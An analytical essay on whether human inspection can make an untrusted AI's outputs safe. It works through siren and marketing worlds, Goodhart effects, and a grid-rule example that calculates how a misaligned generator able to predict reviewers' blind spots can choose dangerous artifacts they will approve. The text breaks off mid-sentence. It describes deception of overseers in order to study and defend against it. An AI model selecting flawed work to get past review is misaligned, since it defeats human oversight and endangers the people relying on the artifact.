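# Artifacts optimized by a misaligned generator to pass human review

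## What does it mean to rely on inspecting what an AI produces?

Safety by inspection is the policy of using an untrusted AI system's output only after a reviewer has examined and approved it. The system produces something people can read, such as a design, a plan, a program or a small predictive model. If reviewers find nothing wrong, people put it to use, but the system itself is not allowed to act directly. A programmer who reads AI-written code before adding it to a product already follows this policy on a small scale. The hope is that inspection would still protect people when the system is more capable than they are and nobody has established what its goals are.

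The *generator* is the AI system that produces candidates and decides which one to submit. The *artifact* is the finished work it submits for approval, and the *reviewer* is the person or group who inspects the artifact and accepts or rejects it. A generator is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that conflict with those of the people who commissioned the work. A *false acceptance* is the approval of an artifact that is wrong or dangerous. Any inspection process will have some false acceptances, but a generator may be able to influence which ones occur.

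Suppose a regional power grid sometimes runs short, and its operator must cut supply to some districts to keep the rest powered. The operator asks a large model to write rules for which districts to cut and when. The model submits a list of forty lines, each pairing a condition (on demand, reserve capacity, or the hour, for example) with an order to cut certain districts. The control computer reads down the list and carries out the first line whose condition holds. If no condition holds, nobody loses power. Engineers read the forty lines and approve them, and the list then runs without further involvement from the model.

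### Tool AI and the trouble with explanations

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early statement of the idea in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He used Google Maps as his model. The software scores many routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and nothing in the software would lead it to deceive them.

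Karnofsky generalized this into a distinction between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes A, while a tool tells its user what A is, what it would probably bring about, and which other actions also scored well. He thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the steps that follow, as they can in nearly all existing software, so even an extremely capable system could run as a tool and leave people to act. He granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, because an instruction to summarize is not an instruction to maximize anything.

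Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute criticized that last step. One objection concerned the search. No planner can examine every possible action, so its recommendations depend on which plans its shortcuts make easy to find, as well as on the stated goal. His more damaging objection concerned the summary. The full reason the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a future planner recommends a DNA sequence to cure a cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the resulting protein folds as promised. Somebody will then require that plans be understandable, which adds a second optimization, in which the program selects the display that produces the right state in the user's mind. False reassurance can score well if the target is the user's satisfaction, and a gloomy forecast that causes its own fulfilment scores well even if the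 target is accurate belief. Yudkowsky also conceded that he had not got far in saying precisely what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion adds, and the field had not got far either.

Whether Karnofsky's argument holds depends on how the display step works. If the step produces a fixed printout, like a line on a map, his argument holds because the format leaves no room for persuasion. If the step searches over possible explanations, Yudkowsky's worry applies, whatever the program is called. His reply shows that "it just shows you the plan" is no evidence that such a search wouldn't deceive people, but it doesn't establish that the search would.

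*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should learn what its user knows and finds confusing, and teach accordingly, as a tutor does. A misaligned model could use the same understanding to produce flawed work that the user would fail to notice was flawed. The paper acknowledges that its approach depends on a cooperative model and is less suited to high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive. It suggests that researchers might still get useful evidence from a hostile model by questioning it while altering its internals, since the model would have to keep any false story consistent with what they can observe directly.

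In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason experts seemed unworried about AI risk, and that contact with the field had changed his view. His longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to get. He also thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools but had become less confident that anyone could build them.

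### A small program in place of a large model

Another proposal tries to do without the explanation. The large model writes a small program that people can read, and that program does the job. Someone who could never verify a large model's decisions one by one might be able to verify, once, the program that makes them. Reviewers read the mechanism itself, so there is no separate summary for anyone to polish. The grid list is an example of this approach.

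Such programs are attractive because they have a property that Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, calls interpretability before inference. People can read a decision tree or a set of rules before running it, and its contents fully determine its behaviour on every input. Methods that probe a neural network after the fact offer nothing comparable.

Large models can now write these things rather well. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system named CLIPPER that asks a language model for one rule at a time. The surrounding program shows the model a sample of labelled examples, takes the rule it proposes, scores that rule on all the training data, then raises the weight of the examples that the rules so far get wrong and asks again. The finished classifier computes

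$$F(x) = b + \sum_t \alpha_t r_t(x),$$

where $r_t(x)$ is 1 if rule $t$ applies to case $x$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_t$ is the weight the rule earned in training, and $b$ is a starting value. A positive total means yes. Only the rules that apply to a case affect its result, so a person can work through any single decision by hand, and no language model runs when the classifier is in use.

When both methods were limited to samples of 100 examples per round, CLIPPER had a lower error rate than a conventional rule search at all nine training sizes (22.5 against 23.4 percent at 1,200 training examples). Its median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setup. So making the rules readable did not reduce accuracy much, at least on ordinary tables of data about income, loans or customer turnover.

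A side experiment by Kumar and colleagues matters more for inspection than their headline result. When they replaced the names of datasets, columns and categories with meaningless identifiers, average error rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent, because the language model had been using background knowledge to choose its rules. This is mostly good news, since that knowledge is the reason to use a large model for the task. But it also means that part of the reason for a rule stays in the generator and never appears in the artifact, so the reviewer can't inspect it. The paper's ethics statement makes the related point that benchmark accuracy and rules that execute do not establish that a classifier is fit to make decisions about individuals.

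People have started to use this arrangement for serious work, including safety work. Kumar and colleagues mention a 2026 investigation by the AI evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. The investigators worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns for sorting messages. They preferred this to having the agents sort the messages directly, because METR had seen agents describe other agents' conduct too charitably. The same sort of agent helped write the patterns, but a person could read a pattern, which wasn't possible with an agent's judgment.

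For tasks too big for a short program, some developers try to make the large model itself more legible. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. For any stretch of output, it can identify the input words, concepts and training data that contributed. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with two to sixteen times more computing power, and the performance loss from legibility did not grow with scale in their experiments. This is an advance, because interpretable models were long assumed to perform poorly. Still, part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, and the concept layer sits on top of a large conventional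 network that nobody can read line by line.

Yang doubts that this last gap can close. A large model internally represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, and forcing each dimension to carry one clear meaning would lose most of that capacity. If that is right, small artifacts can be fully readable but large ones only partly, and people who want to inspect everything will have to limit themselves to jobs that about forty lines can do.

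### What forty lines show

A reviewer can learn a lot from reading the grid list. It shows every condition and every district that each line would cut. Given a particular evening's readings, an engineer can work out by hand exactly which line takes effect. A reviewer can also easily establish some general guarantees, such as that a district no line names will never lose power because of this list. There are only forty-one possible outcomes, including the one where nothing happens.

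Line 30 is harder to understand than it looks, because it takes effect only when its own condition holds and the previous twenty-nine all fail, so its meaning depends on everything above it. If each line tests a separate yes-or-no fact, the facts can combine in $2^{40}$ ways, about 1.1 trillion, and the list sorts all of them into forty-one groups. The line that defines a group is easy to read, but the combinations in the group are hard to picture. The list is already about three times as long as CLIPPER's longest median rule set.

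Some of the information a reviewer needs is not on the page. The list specifies what happens at a given level of reserve capacity, but not how often the grid reaches that level, whether the named sensor measures what its name suggests, or what a two-hour cut does to the people in a district. The reviewer has to learn these facts about the region from elsewhere. (Whether anyone can foresee the consequences of a very capable system's output is disputed.) The list also doesn't record why a threshold has one value and not a slightly different one, or which other lists the generator could have submitted.

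A reviewer can miss a danger in two ways. An engineer who skims a dangerous line at the end of a long day makes a *random miss*, which happens by chance and which a second look would probably correct. An engineer who reads the line with full attention and understands it, but lacks the knowledge to see that it is dangerous, makes a *systematic miss*. The artifact's own features cause this miss, and the same engineer would make it again next week. A kind of danger that a reviewer reliably fails to notice is that reviewer's *blind spot*. More time and alertness reduce random misses but do very little about blind spots.

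### Where a bad list comes from

A dangerous line in the approved list could have got there through honest error, through selection for approval that nobody intended as deception, or because a misaligned generator deliberately put it there. The text might be identical in each case, so a reviewer who finds the line learns little about which of these caused it.

Honest errors happen when the generator misunderstands the grid or the request, so they occur where its knowledge is incomplete. The reviewer will be unable to spot some of them, particularly if the model and the engineer learned from the same textbooks, but nothing selects for errors the reviewer would miss. Ordinary quality control was designed for errors like these, and the measured rates at which reviewers miss errors in ordinary work apply fairly well.

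Selection for approval is different because it pushes results in a particular direction, even if nobody intends it to. A process that makes many versions and keeps those that score well with a judge favours whatever the judge likes, including flaws the judge cannot see. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process for readable models. Coding agents wrote predictive models, then repeatedly tested and revised them, and each run yielded between 42 and 103 working versions. Scores rewarded accuracy and readability, which here meant that a language model (not a person) could answer questions about a predictor from its printed description alone. The same agent wrote the predictor and the description.

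The researchers saw this danger, so they told the agents not to simply write out the answers to the test questions, and they reserved 157 of their 200 tests to check that the descriptions were informative in general. The better models did well on the reserved tests. One passed 71 percent of them while predicting nearly as well as the strongest conventional method, which passed 17 percent. In this case, selecting for the score seems to have produced the quality it was meant to measure. That is encouraging, but the researchers needed unseen questions to find it out, and a human reviewer who has already approved a list seldom has such a set to check it with.

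In the deliberate case, the generator has goals of its own and some idea of what its reviewer overlooks, and it chooses what to submit on that basis. Evidence about this case is mostly indirect. Researchers can reward a model for approval and count the flaws that get through, but they cannot produce on demand a capable model that is hiding its misalignment. Unintended selection therefore matters as evidence. If rewarding approval moves flaws to where reviewers do not look, even when the model does not intend it, a model that deliberately places flaws there should do at least as well, provided it can predict its reviewer.

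Deliberate choice also requires less of the generator than the word "sabotage" usually suggests. The set of possible artifacts it considers before submitting one is its *candidate pool*. For a forty-line grid list, the pool could be enormous, since each small change to thresholds or order gives a new list. Many of those lists would satisfy the engineers, so the generator only has to choose one of them that serves its own ends.

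## How can choosing among many candidates defeat a reviewer who is usually right?

A reviewer who catches nineteen in twenty dangerous artifacts protects well against honest mistakes. But a misaligned generator that can tell which dangerous artifacts the reviewer would miss can submit one of those every time. The nineteen-in-twenty rate describes dangerous artifacts in general, so it doesn't apply to artifacts chosen this way.

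### Siren worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this argument about an artifact as large as an entire future. He supposes that people have built a superintelligent AI that is malicious and has concealed this. They have confined it so tightly that it can only design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, each with a set of steps that would bring it about. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The confinement also forces the AI to do all of this honestly, so its only freedom is in choosing which worlds to present.

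The inspectors judge each world by what Armstrong calls their inspection criteria, which include their values, the measures they use to summarize what they see, the leads they follow up, and any clever schemes they devise for finding out what is really happening. A whole future is far more complicated than these criteria, so they determine only some of its features and the AI can arrange the rest as it likes. The AI then looks for a design that satisfies the criteria and contains as much harm as possible. Armstrong expects a superintelligence to succeed at this unless the criteria are perfect, in which case people would already have solved the problem of specifying what they value. He calls the resulting design a siren world.

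The AI in this story can get past the reviewer just by choosing which designs to submit, without lying about any of them. When safety depends on inspection, the generator usually gets to make that choice.

Each added check gives the search one more thing to optimize for. Armstrong considers a process in which a summary function screens the worlds, an automated test examines the survivors, and a person takes a last look. The search will then favour worlds that pass the summary and the test and charm the person. Armstrong concludes that there is "no way around this problem".

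That conclusion is too strong for smaller artifacts. Simple criteria sometimes leave no room for harm, as with the guarantee that the grid list can never cut a district it doesn't name. The argument holds only if some of the unchecked features matter, which is almost certain for a whole future and less so for forty lines. Filters also remove candidates. An unlimited pool will probably still contain one that passes every check and does the harm the generator wants, but a limited pool may not.

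### Marketing worlds, and how rare the traps are

Armstrong next considers the case without a malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible at all, a search through every possible world for the one that best meets the criteria might find one that nobody designed. He concedes that siren worlds should be rarer than real utopias, because a siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to hide it. In this case he worries more about the *marketing world*, which is built only to impress. Unlike a siren world, which is bad on purpose and hides it, a marketing world has no hidden purpose, and whatever is bad about it is a side effect of the effort that went into looking good.

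Armstrong illustrates this with two superintelligences competing for an inspector's approval. One has a world of happy, independent people whom it does not aggressively compel. The other has a world of human-looking puppets that can display any feeling on command. He expects the puppets to score higher on whatever scale the inspector uses, since they can do exactly what the scale rewards.

Siren worlds correspond to the deliberate kind of bad grid list, and marketing worlds to the kind produced by unintended selection for approval. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a small case from a production system. A revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

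In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect a similar effect when AI systems do safety research. They argue that even without deliberate sabotage, training on human approval would concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They infer this from how such training works and do not measure the effect.

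One reader of the siren worlds post suggested that a siren world might need a longer description than a good one, since its builder must both understand human values and convincingly imitate a world that honours them. Siren worlds would then be rarer than good ones. Armstrong replied that they are indeed rare, and are a threat only "because they score so high on an optimisation scale".

His answer works for a search that returns the top scorer, provided siren worlds outscore all the good ones. A single siren world in the pool is then enough to defeat the search, and the chance of having one depends on the pool's size as well as on how rare siren worlds are. If reviewers simply accept or reject, a hostile generator's artifact only has to pass, even if some safe ones look better. Armstrong accordingly agreed with another reader that choosing any acceptable world at random, one of his remedies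 for undirected searches, would not help when a malicious AI supplies the worlds.

Another reader accepted siren worlds but found marketing worlds implausible, because the things people value tend to occur together. An engineer who wants a car to be fast and efficient will make it aerodynamic without being told to. Likewise, a society that is free, educated and prosperous will probably have little crime. Armstrong answered that many worlds may have a lot of two good things, while the world with the most of one has little of the other. If someone asked only for the lowest abortion rate, the chosen world might contain no pregnancies, or no people.

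The strongest objection is that the best-looking world, though probably not the best, should be no worse than a random acceptable one. The inspection criteria are people's best estimate of what they value, so a high score on them is no reason to expect low value. If looks and quality are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, choosing the best-looking one is no worse on average than choosing at random, and if they are even slightly positively related, it is better. Armstrong accepted this and relied instead on a separate claim, that effort spent on appearance takes away from quality. In his example, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

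Which of them is right seems to depend on how large the reviewers' errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses a result about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the measure, $\mathcal{G}$ the real goal, and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. If people keep only the candidates that score above some threshold $q$, the average real quality of what they keep is

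$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{G} \mid \mathcal{M} \geq q].$$

How this average changes as the threshold rises depends on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how often the measure is wrong by an extreme amount compared with how often candidates are extremely good. As the tail gets heavier, raising the threshold further becomes useless, and with a still heavier tail it becomes harmful. Armstrong's critic describes the useless case at worst, while Armstrong describes the harmful one. The theorem doesn't determine which case applies to engineers reading grid lists, because that depends on how badly they can overrate a list.

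Much of this dispute is irrelevant when the generator is hostile. The critic's defence depends on quality being, at worst, unrelated to appearance among the candidates that would pass. A misaligned generator creates a relation between the two by choosing, from those candidates, one that serves its own ends.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose earlier proposal had partly inspired the post, asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search required only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would require people to have more or less solved how to specify their values. His reply assumes that checking is much harder than producing, which many researchers dispute.

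### Plans that people will not want to stop

Two years earlier, Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky's case for tool AI, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. It imagines a plan to kill everyone one by one, starting with Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could simply start carrying it out, but a tool would gain nothing by proposing it, even in disguised form, because people would grow suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. A plan that relies on people to carry it out works only if they cannot stop it once it has begun or, more likely, do not want to stop it until it is too late. Armstrong infers that anyone who asks such a system for effective plans is in effect asking for seductive ones.

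Whether this follows depends on how the system scores its plans, as commenters on the post pointed out. If a program ranks plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out, people's reactions to the proposal don't affect the score, and nothing pushes the program towards more appealing plans. Appeal matters a great deal if the program instead ranks plans by what would happen after it showed them to people. Karnofsky had the first kind of program in mind. A misaligned generator behaves like the second, since it is optimized for certain results and can get them only through approval. One commenter noted that the human veto also helps here, because a plan that nobody would accept achieves nothing, so a generator that anticipates the veto will drop its most horrifying plans.

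Armstrong's point also implies that the generator has to do more than win approval once, because the grid operator can withdraw an approved list after one bad evening. A dangerous list therefore has to do its harm before the operator withdraws it, or do harm that nobody traces back to it. Fewer lists will meet that condition than will merely work badly.

### The grid list in numbers

How much a generator gains by choosing can be worked out for the grid list. The figures below are illustrative, and the calculation rests on these assumptions:

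- The generator considers $N$ candidate lists, drawn independently, and each has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.
- Every list is either safe or dangerous, and any dangerous list would suit the generator equally well. "Dangerous" means that the harm would be done before anyone withdrew the list.
- The engineers miss 5 percent of dangerous lists and approve 90 percent of safe ones.
- Their decisions are entirely systematic, so a given list either always gets past them or never does.
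- The generator submits one list and cannot try again if the engineers reject it.
- The engineers do not become stricter because they suspect the generator.
- When the generator can recognize danger or predict the engineers, it does so without error. (Real predictions would be imperfect, which lowers the figures.)

An honest generator submits a list at random. The chance that the list is dangerous and the engineers miss the danger is $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, and the chance that it is safe and they approve it is $0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.891$. The dangerous share of everything they approve is

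$$\frac{0.0005}{0.0005 + 0.891} \approx 0.00056,$$

or about 0.06 percent. That is roughly one approved list in 1,800.

A larger pool does not change this figure if the generator only looks for a list that the engineers will approve and does not favor dangerous ones. It could search ten thousand candidates and choose at random among the approvable ones, and the chance of choosing a dangerous list would still be about 0.06 percent. This is the critic's point against marketing worlds. If reviewers only answer yes or no, and dangerous lists don't tend to look better than safe ones, selecting for approval does not raise the risk. Selection raises the risk in the marketing case because graded scores reward a flaw.

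Now suppose the generator is trying to submit a dangerous list and can recognize one, but cannot predict what the engineers will notice. A pool of a thousand candidates will almost certainly contain a dangerous list, and the engineers will approve it 5 percent of the time. That is a hundred times the rate for an honest generator, which is 0.05 percent per submission. But the engineers will catch the dangerous list the other 95 percent of the time, so this is a poor strategy for a generator trying to keep its position.

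A generator that can also predict the engineers searches for a list that is dangerous and that they will miss. Each candidate has a 0.0005 chance of being both, so the chance that the pool contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^N.$$

The chance that a pool of 1,000 candidates contains at least one such list is 39 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent at about 1,400 candidates and 99 percent at 10,000. A pool of 10,000 contains five such lists on average, and the generator needs only one. Wahi makes the same observation about sampling from language models, where the chance of finding a rare evaluator error depends on how often the error occurs at random and how many samples one draws.

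If the pool contains no dangerous list that the engineers would miss, this generator submits a safe one that it knows they will approve. The engineers therefore never reject anything it submits and never catch it attempting harm, so their record with it looks perfect whether or not it found a dangerous list. A separate test on randomly chosen dangerous lists would correctly show that the engineers catch 95 percent, but it wouldn't measure how well they do against lists chosen because they would miss them.

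Assuming independent draws probably overstates the generator's chance of success. Two lists that differ only by a small change to one threshold will usually both be dangerous or both be safe, and the engineers will usually react to them in the same way. Ten thousand variations on a few designs might therefore give the generator only as many chances as a few hundred independent candidates. But a capable generator could search where it expects to find a dangerous list that passes review, instead of drawing at random. A single value of $N$ doesn't capture either effect, so the formula is better for seeing how the risk grows than for predicting a rate.

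### Random misses give the generator nothing to select

The result depends most on the misses being systematic. If they were entirely random, the engineers would still miss 5 percent of dangerous lists, but only because their attention occasionally lapsed, so every dangerous list would have the same 5 percent chance of passing. Searching would not help the generator, because a dangerous list chosen from ten million candidates would be no more likely to pass than one chosen from ten. Wahi describes a parallel case in automated scoring, where a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting among the outputs cannot exploit the error.

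Random misses are also easy to reduce. If two engineers read each list independently and both must approve it, a dangerous list gets through only when both miss the danger, which happens $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25$ percent of the time. A third reader lowers that rate to about 0.01 percent.

This protection depends on the generator having a single attempt. If a lone engineer returns dangerous lists as though they contained ordinary mistakes, and the generator can submit another each time, the chance that at least one gets through rises to slightly over half after fourteen attempts. Repeated attempts let the generator exploit random misses, much as prediction lets it exploit systematic ones, but each failed attempt shows a dangerous list to someone who notices the danger. The defence is to treat those rejections as evidence about the generator.

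When misses are systematic, a second engineer with exactly the same blind spots as the first adds nothing, because every list that gets past one gets past the other. If their blind spots are unrelated, the share of dangerous lists that pass both reviews falls to 0.25 percent, as in the random case. The generator can still search for those lists, but it needs a pool about twenty times larger to have the same chance of finding one as it had against a single reviewer.

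| Candidates in the pool | One reviewer, or two with the same blind spots | Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 22% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 92% |

*Chance that a generator able to predict every reviewer finds a dangerous list that all of them approve, when all misses are systematic.*

Real pairs of engineers will fall somewhere between the two columns. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human reviewers share systematic biases, so their judgments provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Two engineers who took the same course and work in the same control room may be much nearer the middle column than their employer supposes. A reviewer from another discipline might add more protection than a third engineer with the same background, even if that reviewer has a higher individual miss rate.

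The distinction between random and systematic error also appears in work on AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models a person as a function from each question to a probability distribution over answers. A procedure that consults this person can overcome the noise by asking the same question often enough. It has to handle systematic error separately, because if the person leans towards the wrong answer, asking again only makes that answer look more certain.

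### Telling the two kinds of miss apart

A miss rate of 5 percent can come from random or systematic errors, and the table applies only to the systematic ones. Psychologists can separate the two by showing people the same thing twice. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked volunteers to find a letter T among many Ls, and mixed two copies of every display into the sequence. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares of Ts that a person misses on the first and second showing, and $P_{12}$ the share missed both times. If misses are random, $P_{12}$ should equal $P_1 \times P_2$. If they are fully systematic, it should equal the smaller of $P_1$ and $P_2$, because the person misses the same Ts again.

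People routinely miss 5 to 10 percent of targets in searches like this, even when the letters are clear. With white letters on plain grey, volunteers missed the same target twice almost exactly as often as chance predicts, so nearly all the errors were random. The researchers then used letters of varying faintness on a mottled background that roughly imitated a mammogram. The volunteers missed more targets, and their errors became a mixture of random and systematic, with faint targets accounting for more of the systematic ones. A generator looking for a flaw that reviewers reliably miss would therefore find it among the hard-to-see ones, where a second look helps least.

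Li and colleagues also derive the share $d$ of targets that a person will always miss:

$$d = \frac{P_{12} - P_1 P_2}{1 - P_1 - P_2 + P_{12}}.$$

The grid operator could use the same test. If engineers read a set of dangerous lists twice, far enough apart to have forgotten them, and miss 5 percent on each reading, including 2 percent that they miss both times, the formula gives a $d$ of about 1.9 percent. Random lapses on the other lists account for the rest of the 5 percent. A generator that can predict the engineers now has fewer lists to look for, but in a pool of 10,000 it still has an 85 percent chance of finding one they always miss. So even if most of the engineers' misses are random, a large pool can still defeat them.

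Some systematic misses are easy to reduce. In further experiments, the researchers tried to direct the volunteers' attention. Neither a dot that jumped around the display nor a frame that moved across it in a spiral made a difference. Drawing a box around every letter reduced misses, mostly the systematic ones. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Errors in visual search*, tracked people's eyes and found that the boxes worked mainly by drawing their gaze to places they would otherwise have skipped. Nearly all the benefit was for the faintest targets.

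Requiring engineers to sign off on each line of the grid list separately might have a similar effect if their blind spots come from lines they tend to skip. It would help much less with blind spots that come from missing knowledge, a problem the volunteers didn't have because they all knew what a T looks like.

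## Is checking an artifact easier than making one?

Armstrong assumed in his answer to Christiano that evaluating is harder than searching. Christiano thinks searching is harder in most fields. If he is right, reviewers could safely use work they could not have produced themselves.

Part of the appeal of his view comes from computer science. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour, and testing a password is far quicker than guessing it. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe NP is larger, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

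John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that this proves very little. NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions, so the conjecture compares checking with finding only where checking is already easy. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, since it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it halts.

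One reader replied that for any fixed yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than solving, because a checker can always ignore the submitted answer and solve the problem. That is true, but someone writing a program that halts isn't answering a question about somebody else's program. They can pick an easy case, while the checker has to judge whatever program is submitted. The grid operator's engineers are in the checker's position. They could write a cautious list using only conditions they understand well, and still be unable to judge a list built from conditions they would never have chosen.

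### Sending unclear work back

Christiano replies that reviewers can choose what they are willing to judge. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means, but the customer can avoid both by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, if a reviewer wants a program that halts and receives one that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, the reviewer can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts.

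This policy has a drawback, which Christiano has acknowledged elsewhere. If an AI defends its design for a particle accelerator with physics that nobody can follow, refusing to approve the design means permanently giving up some of what the AI could do for people.

Wentworth worries that an adversary will look for work that seems clearly good but isn't, rather than submit borderline cases. Sending back whatever looks doubtful doesn't protect against this, because a flaw in a reviewer's blind spot doesn't make the work look doubtful. A commenter on a later Wentworth post thought a good reviewer would rarely be confident and wrong in this way. That may be true, but the grid calculation shows that rarity helps little once a generator can search for the exceptions.

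Christiano also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that this holds only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. He argued that if missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that almost nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

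A meaningful chance of being caught is enough to deter an employee who can't tell which frauds the auditors will notice, but not one who can. Christiano's everyday cases are therefore good evidence for delegating to a generator that predicts its reviewers poorly, but they are weak evidence about a generator that predicts them well.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

Christiano and Wentworth agree that it is harder to establish that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. Christiano thinks this is almost entirely because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding a flaw in a single place, while a defender has to spread theirs over the whole program. But once somebody claims that a particular line contains a vulnerability, the defender only has to check that line, and a correct claim is usually quick to confirm. Reviewers can therefore leave the search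 for flaws to another AI and judge only the ones it reports.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, makes the same case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argues that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it themselves. The proposal depends on how well AI critics find flaws, which has to be tested empirically.

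It also depends on people recognizing a flaw when they are shown it. Christiano asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, or to recognize them when shown one, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that they are rare. As indirect evidence, he argued that juries are notoriously unreliable, so there must be trials in which one lawyer correctly identifies a flaw in the other's case and ordinary jurors can't tell that the lawyer is right.

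Christiano answered that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm. People can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, flaws that take a hundred hours, and flaws that only an expert can confirm. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, he would expect people to find many that are very hard to confirm. In software, someone who can't persuade others that a vulnerability exists can demonstrate it by breaking into the system. Christiano had also looked at some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them.

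The contest is weaker evidence than it looks, since an entrant can win only with a trick the judges can confirm. But the point about degrees is good, and Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about software. His argument applies less well to the grid list. Breaking into a computer does little harm if its owner has agreed, but nobody would black out a city to show that line 30 is dangerous. The person making the claim would have to use a simulation, and the engineers would then have to decide whether the simulation is right.

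### Easier is not the same as easy

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He guessed that Christiano believes something stronger than his slogan, that verification is generally easy, and that this belief accounts for most of their differences in view. Wentworth thinks most things in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. One example is a desk and screen that make him hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without noticing, and when his neck hurts later, he has to investigate to find out why. Buyers don't know to look for the problem, so manufacturers have no incentive to fix it. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

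Several commenters objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. One said a keyboard's unnoticed faults mattered only if making a better keyboard from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that people who have no idea how to make a water bottle can tell whether theirs is watertight. Wentworth accepted that buyers can delegate whatever they can easily check, but argued that with AI, a single property is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it and people can't easily verify it. His candidates included strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI. A critic replied that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, and that developers could learn something about how their training produces deception by finding the simpler forms.

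Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Delegation saves work only if checking takes less effort than making, but whether inspection makes it safe depends on how often reviewers accept the dangerous artifacts that a particular generator would submit. An engineer might find forty lines of code much easier to read than to write and still miss the one that makes the code dangerous.

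Wentworth also argued that most real problems lie outside NP. For example, he can't write down a test that would identify the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. A commenter thought this made complexity theory irrelevant to the dispute, because choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem until somebody states it as one. A computer can check the grid operator's requirement that a list never cut power to the hospital's district, but it can't check that the cuts are fair until somebody decides what fairness requires.

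Results don't always show whether an artifact was good, either. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that the company can't test in advance. When the product fails, the worker who made a connector may be unable to tell whether the connector was at fault.

### How many convincing proposals are correct?

Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed building an AI system just good enough to do alignment research and having people evaluate what it produces. Wentworth objected in the comments that selecting research because it looks promising to human reviewers also favors research that fools them.

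Another commenter put numbers on this. There are $2^{10000}$ possible texts of 10,000 bits. Perhaps $2^{1000}$ of them are coherent English, $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and $2^{100}$ are proposals that would actually work. If all the working proposals also look promising, the share of promising proposals that work is

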